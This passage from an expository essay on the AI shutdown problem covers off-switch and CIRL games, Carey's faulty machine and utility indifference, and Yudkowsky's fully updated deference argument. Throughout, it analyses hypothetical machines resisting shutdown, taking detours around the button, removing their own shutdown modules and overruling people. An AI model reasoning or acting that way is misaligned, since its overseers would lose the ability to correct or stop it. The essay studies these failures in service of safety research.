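They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks about modern code. She then knows any request concerns modern code, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best they can do without talking to each other, and it requires the assistant to act without asking her half the time.

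Garber and colleagues show that the 2016 theorem works because the robot in the original game knew nothing relevant that the human didn't. They proved that whenever this is true, always deferring is among the robot's best plans, even if the human doesn't know everything. If instead the human knows nothing relevant that the robot doesn't, never deferring is among the best plans.

Full communication solves the problem. If the assistant can tell the woman which type of code it has, she can approve the code only when it will work. The average payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant can always ask. The average payoff is also 2 if she instead tells the assistant which version she has and it decides alone. The direction of communication affects whether the assistant defers to her, but not the payoff.

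The effect of partial communication on deference is less predictable. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which giving the machine one more possible message changes its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. Extra messages never lower the best payoff the human and machine can achieve together, but the plan that achieves it may involve less deference.

Giving the human more information can have the same effect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, she at first sees only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is then for the assistant always to ask, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, the average rises to 4/3, but the assistant runs one type of code without asking. Her extra knowledge lets them avoid the worst combination and run the code in every other case, but only if she can tell from the assistant's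 request which type of code it has.

These plans require the human to understand why the machine is asking. Garber and colleagues also considered a human who ignores what a request reveals about the machine's information. In some games, telling her more about the situation lowers the average payoff, so a machine designed to help her could have a reason to keep her less informed.

In the file example, bypassing the woman is in her interest, and she would agree to the plan in advance if she understood it. But someone watching the assistant run code without permission couldn't easily tell whether it was following this plan or had misjudged what she wanted.

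### Repeated decisions and costly questions

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so a robot that shuts down loses only the action the human has just rejected. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a LessWrong post, Freedman and Gleave (2022) consider a game that lasts 100 rounds. The human can tell the robot to shut down, but the robot decides whether to comply. It has two possible actions: a, which is worth −1 each time, and b, which is worth 1. The robot doesn't know these values.

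Suppose the robot proposes action *a* in the first of 100 rounds, and a perfectly rational human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that *a* is bad, but 99 rounds remain and action *b* might be good. It therefore does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes *b* in the next. It has ignored the instruction to shut down because the robot learned only that *a* was bad.

Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting her also answer "wait", meaning the robot should drop the proposal but stay on. If she tells the robot to shut down when she could have said "wait", it can infer that nothing else it might do is worthwhile, so it has no reason to stay on.

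The fix works only if she uses the two answers correctly. In a long game, the robot may ask her to approve a plan covering many steps, and people are worse at judging long plans than single actions. For example, she might wrongly tell the robot to shut down one time in ten. Freedman and Gleave expect such errors to become more common as plans grow longer, which would make the robot more willing to ignore her.

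The human could insist on approving each small step, but then the robot would have to ask constantly. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. If answering takes any effort, the best robot will sometimes act without asking. A commenter on their post doubted that approving small steps would be safe, because a person who approved every bit that a machine sent over the internet would have no idea what the whole message would do.

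Benavoli and colleagues also examined what happens when a robot is penalised for sending messages. With any penalty at all, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences never asks her, even if she is perfectly rational. They advise people who want a working off switch not to impose such a penalty.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) models repeated decisions differently. At each step, the machine either acts alone or asks for oversight, and it learns from its rewards to ask when the risk is high. The original game is a special case of it, but in the new model the incentive to ask comes from how the rewards are set up, so the machine need not be uncertain about the human's goals.

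Even within a single round, a robot may have other ways to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that the human's decision was the robot's only source of information about U in their model. With another source, the robot might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Suppose the less confident Rob could find out exactly what Alice thinks of the hotel by reading her old travel diaries. That would be worth 18, the same as asking a perfect Alice and more than asking one who makes mistakes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats the lack of other sources as a third condition for deference, alongside a well-calibrated machine and a reasonably rational human.

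### What the value-of-information argument assumes

Good's theorem places several conditions on the machine and the human, and Neth doubts that real cases will meet them.

A machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free information, and so may one that works with ranges of probabilities because it lacks the evidence for exact ones. A referee suggested that designers could avoid building such machines. Neth replied that many people are averse to risk and ambiguity, and may want a machine that acts for them to share these attitudes.

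Updating beliefs correctly is also hard. In general, even approximating the exact calculation is at least as hard as famously difficult problems such as finding the shortest route through many cities. A machine with unlimited computing power could still malfunction, because it is a physical object, and a sensible machine would allow for this.

Learning must take no time or resources, and must not change what the machine can do or what the human wants. But if Rob describes the hotel attractively enough, the proposal itself may make Alice want it. Neth worries that a machine could have an incentive to give people preferences that are easier to satisfy, and allowing them to switch it off wouldn't remove this incentive.

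Finally, the human's answer has to reveal what she really wants. A robot might mishear her, which engineers could probably fix, but people also lie about their preferences, sometimes to themselves. A machine designed to assume everyone is sincere would be bad at any task that requires understanding people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

Of these objections, the one about misleading answers matters most in practice, because such answers are common and the hotel example shows that even a low rate of them can be enough for the objection to hold.

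### When overruling the human is what she would want

Defenders of the Berkeley approach can reply that a robot should not always defer to someone who judges badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already made this point with the toddler in the self-driving car. In a similar example from Milli and colleagues, a car should let its owner take over if it is driving too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident. Gleave, commenting on his own post, wrote that he wouldn't want an assistant that asked for approval before every minor action. He preferred one that asks only when it is really uncertain, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated.

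This reply is right if the machine has an accurate model of how the human errs and a reasonable prior belief about what she wants. The commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post argued that human irrationality is mostly harmless under these conditions. A robot that knows exactly when Alice tends to give the wrong answer can correct for her errors, so she gets more of what she wants.

Neth accepts that Rob acts rationally, given its beliefs, when it ignores an unreliable Alice. But he objects that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from getting those beliefs right. Designers wanted the robot to defer because they couldn't specify a correct reward function, and a correct prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard to specify. If Alice can err, a robot with a strange prior may decide she is mistaken and carry on.

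The reply is therefore most convincing in cases like the toddler's, where other people can check that the machine understands the task and that the person with the switch doesn't. It is much weaker if the machine's own beliefs are in doubt, which is when people most need the switch. Neth borrows an example from Russell in which a machine's plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident that people would approve and thinks they might answer wrongly, it may go ahead without asking. Milli and colleagues would eventually like robots to decide when to follow orders, but want them to err on the side of obedience until the robots' models of people are better.

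## When the machine's model of human goals is wrong

A machine can be uncertain about what people want and still be wrong in a way that nothing they tell it will correct. Soares and colleagues raised this problem in January 2015, before the Berkeley group published its account, with the example of an agent that drugs people to satisfy them. The programmers think the design is safe because they can complain if the agent does something alarming. The agent may well listen to their complaints, since these help it learn which drugs work best. But it is certain that satisfaction is the goal, so it still resists being turned off.

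Soares and colleagues accepted that such an agent might seem to change its preferences as it learned, but objected that the programmers couldn't correct a mistake in the rule it uses to work out what it should do. The agent can ask which drug people prefer, but its rule doesn't let it ask whether it should be drugging anyone. Ideally, they wanted a system that in some sense understands that it may be flawed, but thought nobody was close to formalising one.

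The off-switch game does not answer this objection, because it assumes that the robot's initial belief about the action's utility, U, matches the true distribution of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an overconfident robot would be difficult to correct, and left the effects of misspecification to future work. Misspecification here means an error that the agent cannot represent, whether in its prior, its reward model or its model of the human. Carey (2017), then an assistant research fellow at MIRI, took up the problem in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*.

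### A machine with a sign error

In Carey's games, a human recommends an action at each step and the machine decides whether to follow her recommendation. The machine tries to maximise her reward, which depends on a number θ that only she knows. Milli and colleagues had used almost the same setup to study obedience, but Carey allows the machine to have the wrong formula for how her reward depends on θ.

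The first game has no off switch. The machine chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the human, and a risky action, worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 90 per cent of cases the machine has the correct formula. In the other 10 per cent, a programmer's sign error has given it the formula 2 + 52θ for the risky action.

| | If θ is 0 | If θ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
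| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, according to the faulty machine | 2 | 54 |

The machine knows the odds for θ but doesn't allow for errors in its formula. It assumes that the human recommends the best action more than 99 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise.

A machine with the correct formula does what she recommends. If she recommends the safe action, it infers that θ is almost certainly 1 and that the risky action would be a disaster. The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever she recommends, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. It also learns nothing about θ from her. The risky action is always best under its formula, so it interprets a recommendation of the safe action as a slip, which is equally likely for either value of θ.

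In 5 per cent of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95 per cent of cases can add at most 1.9. The game therefore has a negative value whatever policy the human follows, and she would do better never to start the machine. If she always recommends the best action, the value is 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.1 − 2.5 = −1.05.

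Carey then adds an off switch. After the machine sets out to take the risky action, the human can tell it to shut down before it does any harm, and shutting down is worth 0. But the machine still decides whether to comply. The faulty machine expects at least 2 from continuing, so it continues, and the value of the game stays negative.

The machine is uncertain about θ throughout, but this uncertainty doesn't give it a reason to defer to the human. In the off-switch game, a robot gains from waiting for a rational human only if it assigns some probability to U being negative. The faulty machine assigns probability only to U = 2 and U = 54. Both are positive, so it gains nothing by waiting, and the small chance that the human will stop it by mistake gives it a reason not to wait.

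The negative value depends on Carey's numbers. If one machine in twenty had the sign error instead of one in ten, the game would be worth about 0.2 to a human who always recommended the best action. The example shows that a single mistake can remove a machine's whole reason to defer, but it gives no estimate of how often programmers would make one.

### Hard-coding obedience

In Carey's next game, the programmers instead hard-code the machine to shut down whenever the human tells it to, and it chooses its other actions as before. A button that physically overrides the machine would have the same effect.

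The human can now simply recommend the safe action every time and shut the machine down if it starts on the risky one anyway. A working machine follows her recommendation and earns 1, while a faulty one ignores it and earns 0 because she shuts it down. The value of the game under this policy is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. She can raise it to 1.45 by using what she knows about θ, recommending the risky action when θ is 0 and letting it go ahead.

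The override works because it does not depend on the faulty formula. But it gives the machine no incentive to keep the override available, which matters once the machine can avoid the place where the human can use it.

### Ways around the button

Carey's last four games add a detour, a route by which the machine can reach the result of the risky action without giving the human a chance to shut it down. The programmers have still hard-coded the machine to obey a shutdown order, and it knows this. The games differ in the machine's rewards for shutting down and for taking the detour. Carey (2018), the conference version of the paper, gives the exact rewards. The last column lists the requirements from the 2015 corrigibility paper that Carey considers violated.

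| Machine's reward for shutting down | Machine's reward for the detour itself | What the faulty machine does | Value to the human | Requirement broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Takes the detour | Negative | No reason to prevent a press; subagents must obey too |
| 100 | 0 | Shuts down | 0 | No reason to cause a press |
| What it expects from continuing | −0.01 | Lets the human shut it down | 0.9 | None |
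| What it expects from continuing | +0.01 | Takes the detour | Negative | No reason to prevent a press; subagents must obey too |

The earlier game, in which the machine could refuse a shutdown order, violates the most basic requirement, that pressing the button should give the agent reason to shut down. Carey's games thus cover the first four of the five requirements. His list omits the fifth, that the agent should otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

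When the detour carries no penalty, the faulty machine takes it because humans occasionally make mistakes. By its formula, any shutdown would be a mistake and would lose it 2 or 54. The detour removes that risk, so even a tiny chance of a press makes the detour worthwhile.

A reward of 100 for shutting down makes the faulty machine shut down instead of taking the detour, because 100 is more than it could earn by working. A machine with the correct formula shuts down for the same reason, so the human gets nothing from either. The coffee robot had the same problem when its designers set its shutdown reward too high.

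The other two games use what Carey calls a very naive interpretation of utility indifference. A machine that shuts down receives whatever it would have expected from continuing, as estimated when it reaches the point where the human can stop it. Since it loses nothing by shutting down, its choice of route depends only on whether the detour earns or loses it anything. If the detour loses it 0.01, the machine goes past the button and the human can stop it. If the detour earns it 0.01, the machine avoids the button, and in 5 per cent of cases the human again loses 50.

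Carey argued that a small gain from avoiding the button is just as realistic as a small loss. The machine might find another use for the button's parts or for the computing power that runs the button. Armstrong had already admitted that an indifferent AI might dismantle the detonator for raw materials. Carey also pointed out that the detour could represent the machine removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown. A gain of 0.01 would then be enough for it to turn itself into a machine without an off switch, so he counted the requirement about subagents as violated.

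The full compensating term from 2015 has the same fault as the naive version. An agent with that term acts as if nobody will press the button, so it takes any detour that yields even slightly more utility, just as the coffee robot left its helper unconnected to the off switch.

Carey's objection therefore applies to both objective uncertainty and utility indifference, for different reasons. Uncertainty about θ fails because the formula containing θ is wrong. Indifference is meant for an agent whose utility function may be wrong, and it does stop the faulty machine from valuing escape from shutdown for its own sake, but it fails when avoiding the button happens to increase the machine's utility slightly.

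Carey considered raising the reward for shutting down to match the best the machine could get by avoiding shutdown, including the extra 0.01. The machine would then be indifferent between the two, and nothing would determine which it chose. Its designers could tell it to defer to the human whenever it was indifferent. But it would be indifferent wherever it could shut down, so it would have to defer every time. This would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy, a problem Carey left unresolved.

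### Why the earlier theorems don't apply

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by waiting for a rational human, and Milli and colleagues that a robot never lowers the reward on average by departing from its orders. Carey explains that both results assume the robot draws correct conclusions about θ from its evidence. A robot with the wrong formula draws wrong conclusions, and more evidence won't bring it closer to the truth. It can then lower the reward without limit by departing from its orders.

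Carey notes that he could have produced the same failures with a wrong prior instead of a sign error, and related ones with a wrong discount rate, the rate at which the machine reduces the value of later rewards. The machine's model of the human can also be wrong. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), which describes an assistant that helps a person build in the video game Minecraft, earlier work on assistance games (another name for CIRL games) used models of people that can differ significantly from real behavior. An assistant that misunderstands how people communicate could serve them badly even if it had the right formula for their reward.

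Later work treated Carey's result as a condition on the Berkeley approach. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, cites it for the point that a machine may still resist correction if its designers have not specified its uncertainty appropriately. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt wrote that an inaccurate prior undermines people's ability to correct important errors in a CIRL agent by giving it new instructions.

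### The case for a small verified module

Carey's main argument is that people need an off switch in case every other safeguard has failed, for example when the machine has received the operators' instructions and is ignoring them. The switch should therefore work even if the prior, the reward formula or the machine's way of classifying actions contains a critical error.

For uncertainty alone to make a machine accept shutdown, the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so programmers would have to use approximations. These would have to be free of bugs and let the machine learn the right things in every future situation where its goals might turn out to be wrong. Carey thought this would take extreme precision and foresight.

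Carey also doubted that a machine could reliably test its own model. Under the policy-mixing scheme of Milli and colleagues, a robot obeys for a trial period and acts on its own judgement afterwards only if its model fits the orders it received. He describes a robot whose software records a better action and a worse one as the same action. During the trial, the human chooses the better action every time, and the robot passes the test because its model correctly predicts the one action it has on record. From then on, it performs the worse action every time. If the better action was to shut down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

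Carey proposed a separate shutdown module, small and simple enough for engineers to verify its code rigorously. It would detect shutdown commands and override whatever the rest of the machine was doing. The machine should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. All of this should hold even if the reward formula, the prior or the list of available actions is wrong. When MIRI announced the paper, it described such modules as additional lines of defence that a machine would need even if it learned its utility function from people.

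Verification would solve only part of the problem. Engineers might prove that the module always stops the machine when it receives a command, but the hard-coded machines in Carey's games also obeyed every shutdown order they received. They caused harm by preventing the order from reaching them. To prevent this, designers must get the machine's incentives right despite a wide range of possible errors in the rest of its design, which is the problem utility indifference was meant to solve. The incentive to keep the module is also hard to set, because it must outweigh any small gain from removing the module without giving the machine a reason to shut itself down, as the reward of 100 did. Carey set out these conditions but did not offer a design that meets them.

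### How much of the design has to be right

Carey agreed that the Berkeley group's theorems apply if the prior and the reward formula are free of errors. An off switch is still useful in that case. In the hotel example, Alice gains 8 on average because Rob asks her before booking, even if his prior is entirely correct. The disagreement is about whether a guarantee that depends on an error-free prior and reward formula is enough for a last safeguard.

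Designers can also broaden a machine's prior, which would help a great deal in Carey's example. Suppose the faulty machine had given the correct formula a probability of 1 per cent. If the human makes mistakes one time in a hundred, and then picks at random among three options, she would mistakenly order a shutdown about once in 300 times. If the correct formula applied and θ were 1, she would almost certainly give that order. On receiving it, the machine would put the chance that continuing would lose her 50 at about 60 per cent. It would expect continuing to be worth about −19, and would shut down.

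A little doubt is therefore enough, as long as it is about the right thing. The designers have to include the correct formula among the possibilities the machine considers, or at least one close enough to make stopping look sensible. They can easily do this for a sign error they have thought of, but Carey was worried about errors that nobody had thought of, and a broader prior covers only some of these.

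Another reply is that any method can fail if engineers build it wrongly. A verified module could have a faulty sensor, and an indifferent agent could have a bad definition of what counts as a button press. Carey accepted that some part of the system must work for a shutdown button to work, but argued that this part should be small. Engineers have a much better chance of checking one short program than everything a machine believes about human values, so I think this reply shows only that no safeguard is perfect.

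Carey objects to relying on the machine's uncertainty in place of a shutdown mechanism, not to the Berkeley framework as a whole. He ended his paper by saying that it seemed "quite feasible" to describe a system with the kind of module he wanted within CIRL. One of his games comes close, since a CIRL machine with hard-coded obedience and a reward for shutting down is worth 0.9 when the detour carries a small penalty.

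Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks for more evidence from those who think dangerous machines would be hard to stop. He treats CIRL as a standard solution. He argues that a shutdown request is a credible sign that continuing could be catastrophic, so a machine that receives one should raise its estimate of that risk. Critics who reject this, he says, must show that machines would be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically. He gives his dog as an example of an agent that doesn't always do what he wants but isn't a mortal danger to him.

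Carey's faulty machine is an example of the confusion Thorstad has in mind. Emphasis would make no difference to it, because no value of θ in its formula makes stopping the right choice. Thorstad is right that an invented example can't show that real machines are likely to be this confused. But Carey's case for a module doesn't require such confusion to be likely, since people may reasonably want protection against a fault that is unlikely but very harmful.

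Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to reduce how much of the machine's model of human goals has to be right by separating deference from the machine's ordinary task. The machine has five objectives, weighted so that the more important ones dominate. Waiting for the human's decision ranks first and the task ranks last. Because waiting itself scores highly, the machine waits regardless of how valuable it estimates the task to be. Nayebi proved that the probability of a safety failure in a single round is at most proportional to the error in the machine's learned objectives plus the error in its planning.

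If a sign error is in the task objective, the designers can limit the damage by giving the task a very small weight. With a sign error in the objective for deference, the machine would score highly for acting without permission. That error would be so large that Nayebi's upper limit on the probability of failure would exceed 1, so the theorem would provide no guarantee.

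## Whether deference lasts once the machine has learned what it can

Carey's faulty machine had the wrong formula from the start. A machine with a sound model of the human can also stop deferring to her once it has learned enough about what she wants. In the off-switch game, the robot waits because it can learn about U from the human's decision. As the robot learns more by other means, it has less to learn from her decision, but she makes mistakes as often as before.

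Suppose Alice gives Rob the wrong answer one time in ten. If Rob is sure that the hotel is worth 20 to her, booking is worth 20 and asking is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, so Rob books without asking. Rob stops asking well before it is sure. The table shows this as Rob learns about Alice's tastes. Its belief about the hotel's value stays uniform and centred on 20 while the range shrinks.

| Rob's belief about U | Chance that the hotel is bad for Alice | Value of booking | Value of asking | Δ |
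|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 80 | 33% | 20 | 23.3 | 3.3 |
| −20 to 60 | 25% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| −10 to 50 | 17% | 20 | 18.7 | −1.3 |
| Exactly 20 | 0% | 20 | 18 | −2 |

When the range is −20 to 60, Rob gains nothing by asking, although it still assigns a 25 per cent chance to Alice not wanting the hotel. With any narrower range, it books the hotel without asking. If Alice never made mistakes, Δ would fall from 6.7 to 0 as Rob learned, but it would never become negative.

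The general objection is that deference based on uncertainty ends once the machine has learned what it can. Its name comes from Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, which describes the state of research as of 2017. Arbital's index, *By Tag*, attributes the page to Yudkowsky and summarises it as "Why moral uncertainty doesn't stop an AI from defending its off-switch". "Moral uncertainty" is his term for objective uncertainty.

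### Learning the target by watching people

Yudkowsky begins with the case for deference. A machine has several candidate utility functions and believes one of them is its true target. It also believes that people know which one, in the sense that people left to themselves would do fairly well by whichever candidate is correct. The machine starts to pursue the first candidate and sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It infers that the first candidate is wrong. It can now switch to another candidate, pursue a compromise between the others, or shut down and leave matters to people who know the answer.

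Shutting down is best if people would serve the true target better than the machine's compromise between the candidate targets would. This can be true even if people are less capable than the machine, but the candidates have to conflict with one another. In Yudkowsky's example, the only remaining candidates are paperclips and staples. Filling half the universe with each probably does better on average than anything people could plausibly be expected to do, so the machine has no reason to shut down. Yudkowsky expects a realistic machine to consider a much wider range of targets, which makes any compromise worse.

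Suppose, for illustration, that the machine would score 100 if it devoted everything to the true target, that people would score 20 without it, and that all the candidate targets are equally likely. A compromise splits the machine's efforts evenly among them.

| Candidates left | Compromise | Shut down | Stay on, learn the target, then pursue it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 95 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 95 |
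| 100 | 1 | 20 | 95 |

Without the last column, the machine should shut down if more than five candidates remain. The last column shows Yudkowsky's objection that the machine can refuse to shut down, study people until it knows which candidate is correct, and then pursue that one. Studying lowers its score by 5 points, and the plan would still score higher than shutting down if the loss were 75.

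The machine was willing to let people shut it down because it believed their behaviour depended on the true target. But if their behaviour does depend on the target, the machine can also work out the target by watching them.

In the off-switch paper, the possibility of a robot bypassing the human and consulting another source was only a caveat. On Yudkowsky's account, any capable machine that can observe people has such a source.

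If programmers can predict that the machine will eventually want to run things without interference, a machine that predicts at least as well as they do can predict it too, even before it has learned anything. It then has a reason to avoid shutdown now, so that it will still be running when it knows what to do. Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently intelligent machine of this kind will resist correction as much as one that had its final utility function from the beginning.

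That conclusion is plausible for shutdown, but the two machines would differ in other ways. A machine that doesn't yet know whether to make paperclips or staples has a reason not to turn all the available steel into paperclips. Arbital accepts that a young AI might be cautious just because it knew that the world is fragile and that it would do better after another month of learning. Objective uncertainty can therefore make a machine careful while it is learning, even if it doesn't make the machine willing to be switched off.

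### Uncertainty that never goes away

Designers might try to keep the machine permanently uncertain. Yudkowsky considers a machine that believes it can't discover its true target by observation, and finds that this belief conflicts with what deference requires. If human behaviour reveals nothing about the target, people must be doing things that are acceptable under every remaining candidate target. A more capable machine could then probably find something that does better under all of them, and would have no reason to defer to people.

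A related reply is that nobody could identify human values completely. Any record of behaviour fits many combinations of what people want and how they go wrong, so a machine that reasons correctly will never be certain of those values. Suppose Alice always books expensive hotels. She may enjoy luxury, or she may believe that cheap hotels are unsafe. If Rob is considering a luxurious hotel in a dangerous area, her answer would show which explanation is right, but Rob could have learned the same thing by asking her a question last week. If nothing she could say or do would show which is right, her refusal wouldn't either. Rob would then act on an average of the two, like the CIRL robot that can get no more evidence.

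A machine therefore keeps deferring only while it is uncertain about something that the human's decision will reveal and that it can't find out in a better way, so permanent uncertainty isn't enough by itself. This can last a long time. Alice may have heard this morning that her sister is in hospital on the other side of the city, which Rob couldn't have learned by studying her tastes. As long as people keep learning things that their machines don't know, their decisions will be informative. But a machine with access to Alice's messages might have heard about her sister before she did, and Yudkowsky has in mind machines at least that well informed.

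### When the end of deference does harm

If Rob is right that the hotel is worth 20, Alice is better off when Rob stops asking, because she gets 20 every time instead of an average of 18. She loses the power to refuse, which she may care about for its own sake, but the game doesn't count that loss unless U includes it.

Now suppose that the hotel is worth −30 to her and Rob is wrongly sure that it is worth 20. Rob reasons exactly as it did in the harmless case, comparing 20 for booking with 18 for asking, so it books. If it had asked, she would have refused nine times in ten, and her average loss would have been 3 instead of 30.

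A little doubt would help if Rob also understands how Alice makes mistakes. Suppose Rob thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the hotel is worth −30. It asks Alice anyway, for some other reason, and she refuses. Rob now puts the chance that the hotel is bad at about 8 per cent, and still expects booking to be worth about 16. If she refuses again, and Rob thinks her second answer is independent of her first and as likely to be right, the chance rises to 45 per cent. Booking is then worth about −2.5, so Rob doesn't book.

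But Rob may think that Alice's mistakes have a common cause. It might believe that one time in ten she feels guilty about spending money on herself, and then keeps refusing however often it asks. It would learn nothing from her second refusal, or her twentieth, that it hadn't learned from the first, and it would book the hotel over her protests. People do make the same mistake repeatedly, so designers can't avoid this by telling Rob to treat every answer as independent.

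Yudkowsky writes T for the utility function a machine would reach after learning from all the evidence it could reasonably get, and V for what people actually value. If designers knew how to make T close to V, they could tell the machine to improve itself as fast as it could, and they would hardly need a shutdown switch. His argument concerns the harmful case, in which T is far from V. The machine then has the same reasons to resist shutdown as if someone had given it T directly. It also has a reason to stop its designers from changing its learning rule, because a different rule would lead it to a utility function other than T.

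He allowed that a rule for learning V might be much simpler than a full description of V, but wrote that as of 2017 nobody had formally proposed such a rule without others immediately rejecting it.

Arbital lists several cases in which a gap between T and V doesn't lead to conflict. The best achievable outcome may be the same under both, or the machine may have a limited task that leaves most of the world alone. The machine may also expect people to be satisfied enough with its plans not to oppose them, or expect to lose more than it would gain by fighting people.

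### The exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky

In October 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander set out Yudkowsky's argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* and printed Russell's objections to it with Yudkowsky's responses. CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley.

Alexander admitted he had struggled with the argument for a long time, and he reduced it to a short scene. Programmers have tried to build an AI that serves human preferences, but it wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. The programmers rush to switch it off, and point out that if they survive, they will at least make plenty of things in the right colour. The AI asks what that colour is. When they tell it red, it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

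The AI in this scene is uncertain about what people want and takes their answer seriously. But it gets only the colour right, and no answer about colour would make it reconsider the paperclips.

Russell replied that the AI in this example is completely certain of a very bad utility function. This could happen only if its designers gave it a prior in which people want a universe of paperclips in one of three colours and every other possibility has probability zero. In his proposal, the AI starts with a weak prior that rules out very little, and narrows it gradually. While it can still learn more, it chooses cautious actions, asks permission and keeps observing.

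Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort of looking, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can foresee that point and protect itself until then. He also thought that any learning rule anybody knows how to state would settle on an average far from human values, and that a powerful AI maximising that average would be disastrous.

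Russell's second answer applies the off-switch game to the machine's plan to stay on and learn, treating "do nothing, keep observing" as one more action the machine can propose. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he asked, "what's the issue?" If it might do harm, for instance by blocking a railway line or using scarce resources, the machine can't be sure the human will allow it, and it should let her decide.

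This works for a machine that would treat her refusal as evidence that it shouldn't stay on. The paperclip AI wouldn't treat it that way, because staying on leads to more paperclips of the right colour, whatever that colour is. Observation that is harmless in itself may also be the first stage of a harmful plan. When the programmers reach for the switch, they are objecting to what the AI will do after it finishes observing.

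Alexander and Russell also disagreed about small errors. Alexander had written that the same problem arises even if the AI's utility function differs from the true one by only 0.1 per cent. Russell said that if people then got 99.9 per cent of the utility they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than they would be on their own.

These two figures measure different things. A machine might give the right weight to everything people care about except the oxygen in the air, which it ignores. Nearly every situation anyone has experienced had enough oxygen, so in those situations its utility function would agree almost exactly with the true one. But it would use up the oxygen for a trivial gain elsewhere, and people would get far less than 99.9 per cent of what they could have had. Arbital calls this kind of failure Goodhart's Curse, in which an AI that searches for high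 values of an imperfect measure finds the places where the measure is wrong. Russell's reply is correct for a machine whose errors stay small in the outcomes it chooses. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether designers can build one.

Alexander also complained that letting a machine infer preferences only shifts the problem to the rules of inference, which somebody still has to get right the first time. He had spent the day writing and rewriting his article while cursing at his keyboard, for example, and a machine using a badly chosen rule might infer that he enjoyed doing this. Russell compared the complaint to telling someone who had written a square-root algorithm and proved it correct that he had made no progress on finding the square root of a trillion-digit number.

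Yudkowsky conceded that learning preferences is progress towards what he and Alexander call a sovereign, an AI that does the right thing without needing correction, but he denied that it is progress on shutdown. He argued that even an AI with a perfect learning rule wouldn't let people switch it off, and that if the programmers had missed a line of code, it wouldn't let them add it.

Alexander declined to judge between Russell and Yudkowsky, who both knew much more than he did. He thought their disagreement came down to whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct. Russell's argument made sense if it couldn't, and Yudkowsky's made sense if it could.

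### What the objection shows

Defenders of the Berkeley approach have extended Russell's first answer. They argue that people are better off when a machine refuses to shut down because it correctly expects to do more good by staying on. If its expectation is wrong, something has made its beliefs inaccurate. Its designers may have left the truth out of its prior, as in Yudkowsky's example, where the machine assigns zero probability to what people value. Or they may have trained it in a way that rewards effective action more than accurate belief, which commercial competition encourages. On this view, fully updated deference is a combination of familiar problems that would threaten almost any method of making AI safe.

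This is a good diagnosis, but it doesn't restore what designers hoped to get from objective uncertainty, which was a machine they could still correct if they had made a mistake in how it learns values. Uncertainty protects people from errors the machine would have corrected later anyway, such as a wrong first guess about a hotel, but it gives little protection from an error in the learning rule itself, because the machine interprets every complaint according to that rule. Designers therefore still need a rule that leads the machine to acceptable values, and the off switch was supposed to help if they didn't have one.

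They may not need such a rule soon. A machine with much left to learn has good reasons to listen to people, and Alexander thought assistance games could be useful for machines less capable than humans. He imagined a babysitting robot told to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and their mother is barricading the door. A robot with a fixed goal would try to get past her, while one trying to learn what she wants would stay at home. Research on human psychology might also keep pace with AI, so that at each stage the best available model of people would be good enough.

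Some human preferences are also very easy to learn. People don't want machines to kill them, and any machine with a reasonably broad prior would learn this early. The ending of Alexander's scene requires either a very strange prior or a machine whose objective doesn't depend on what people want.

How long a machine keeps deferring depends on how reliable people are. In the hotel example, Rob stopped asking Alice while it still saw a one in four chance of being wrong, because she erred one time in ten. Neth's more confident Rob stopped asking when she erred barely more than one time in a hundred. A machine can therefore stop deferring to unreliable people long before it has learned everything it can from them.

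Another reply is that the table of paperclips and staples undervalues shutdown. People who switched the machine off would probably repair and restart it, or build a better one, rather than go on without help. If people with a repaired machine scored 97 on the true target instead of 20, shutting down would beat the 95 that the machine expects from staying on.

However, the machine will make this comparison using its own candidates. If one of them is what people really want, a repaired machine might well achieve it better, so the first machine has a reason to accept shutdown. The paperclip AI has no such reason, since its programmers would repair it so that it stopped making paperclips.

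Designers could also separate learning from acting by letting a system with little power learn human preferences, then inspecting what it has learned before connecting the result to a more capable agent. Mistakes made during learning would do less damage, and someone might notice a wrong goal before the more capable agent could pursue it. The inspectors would need to be able to read what the system had learned and to recognise errors that showed up only in untested situations.

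### Doubting one's own conclusions

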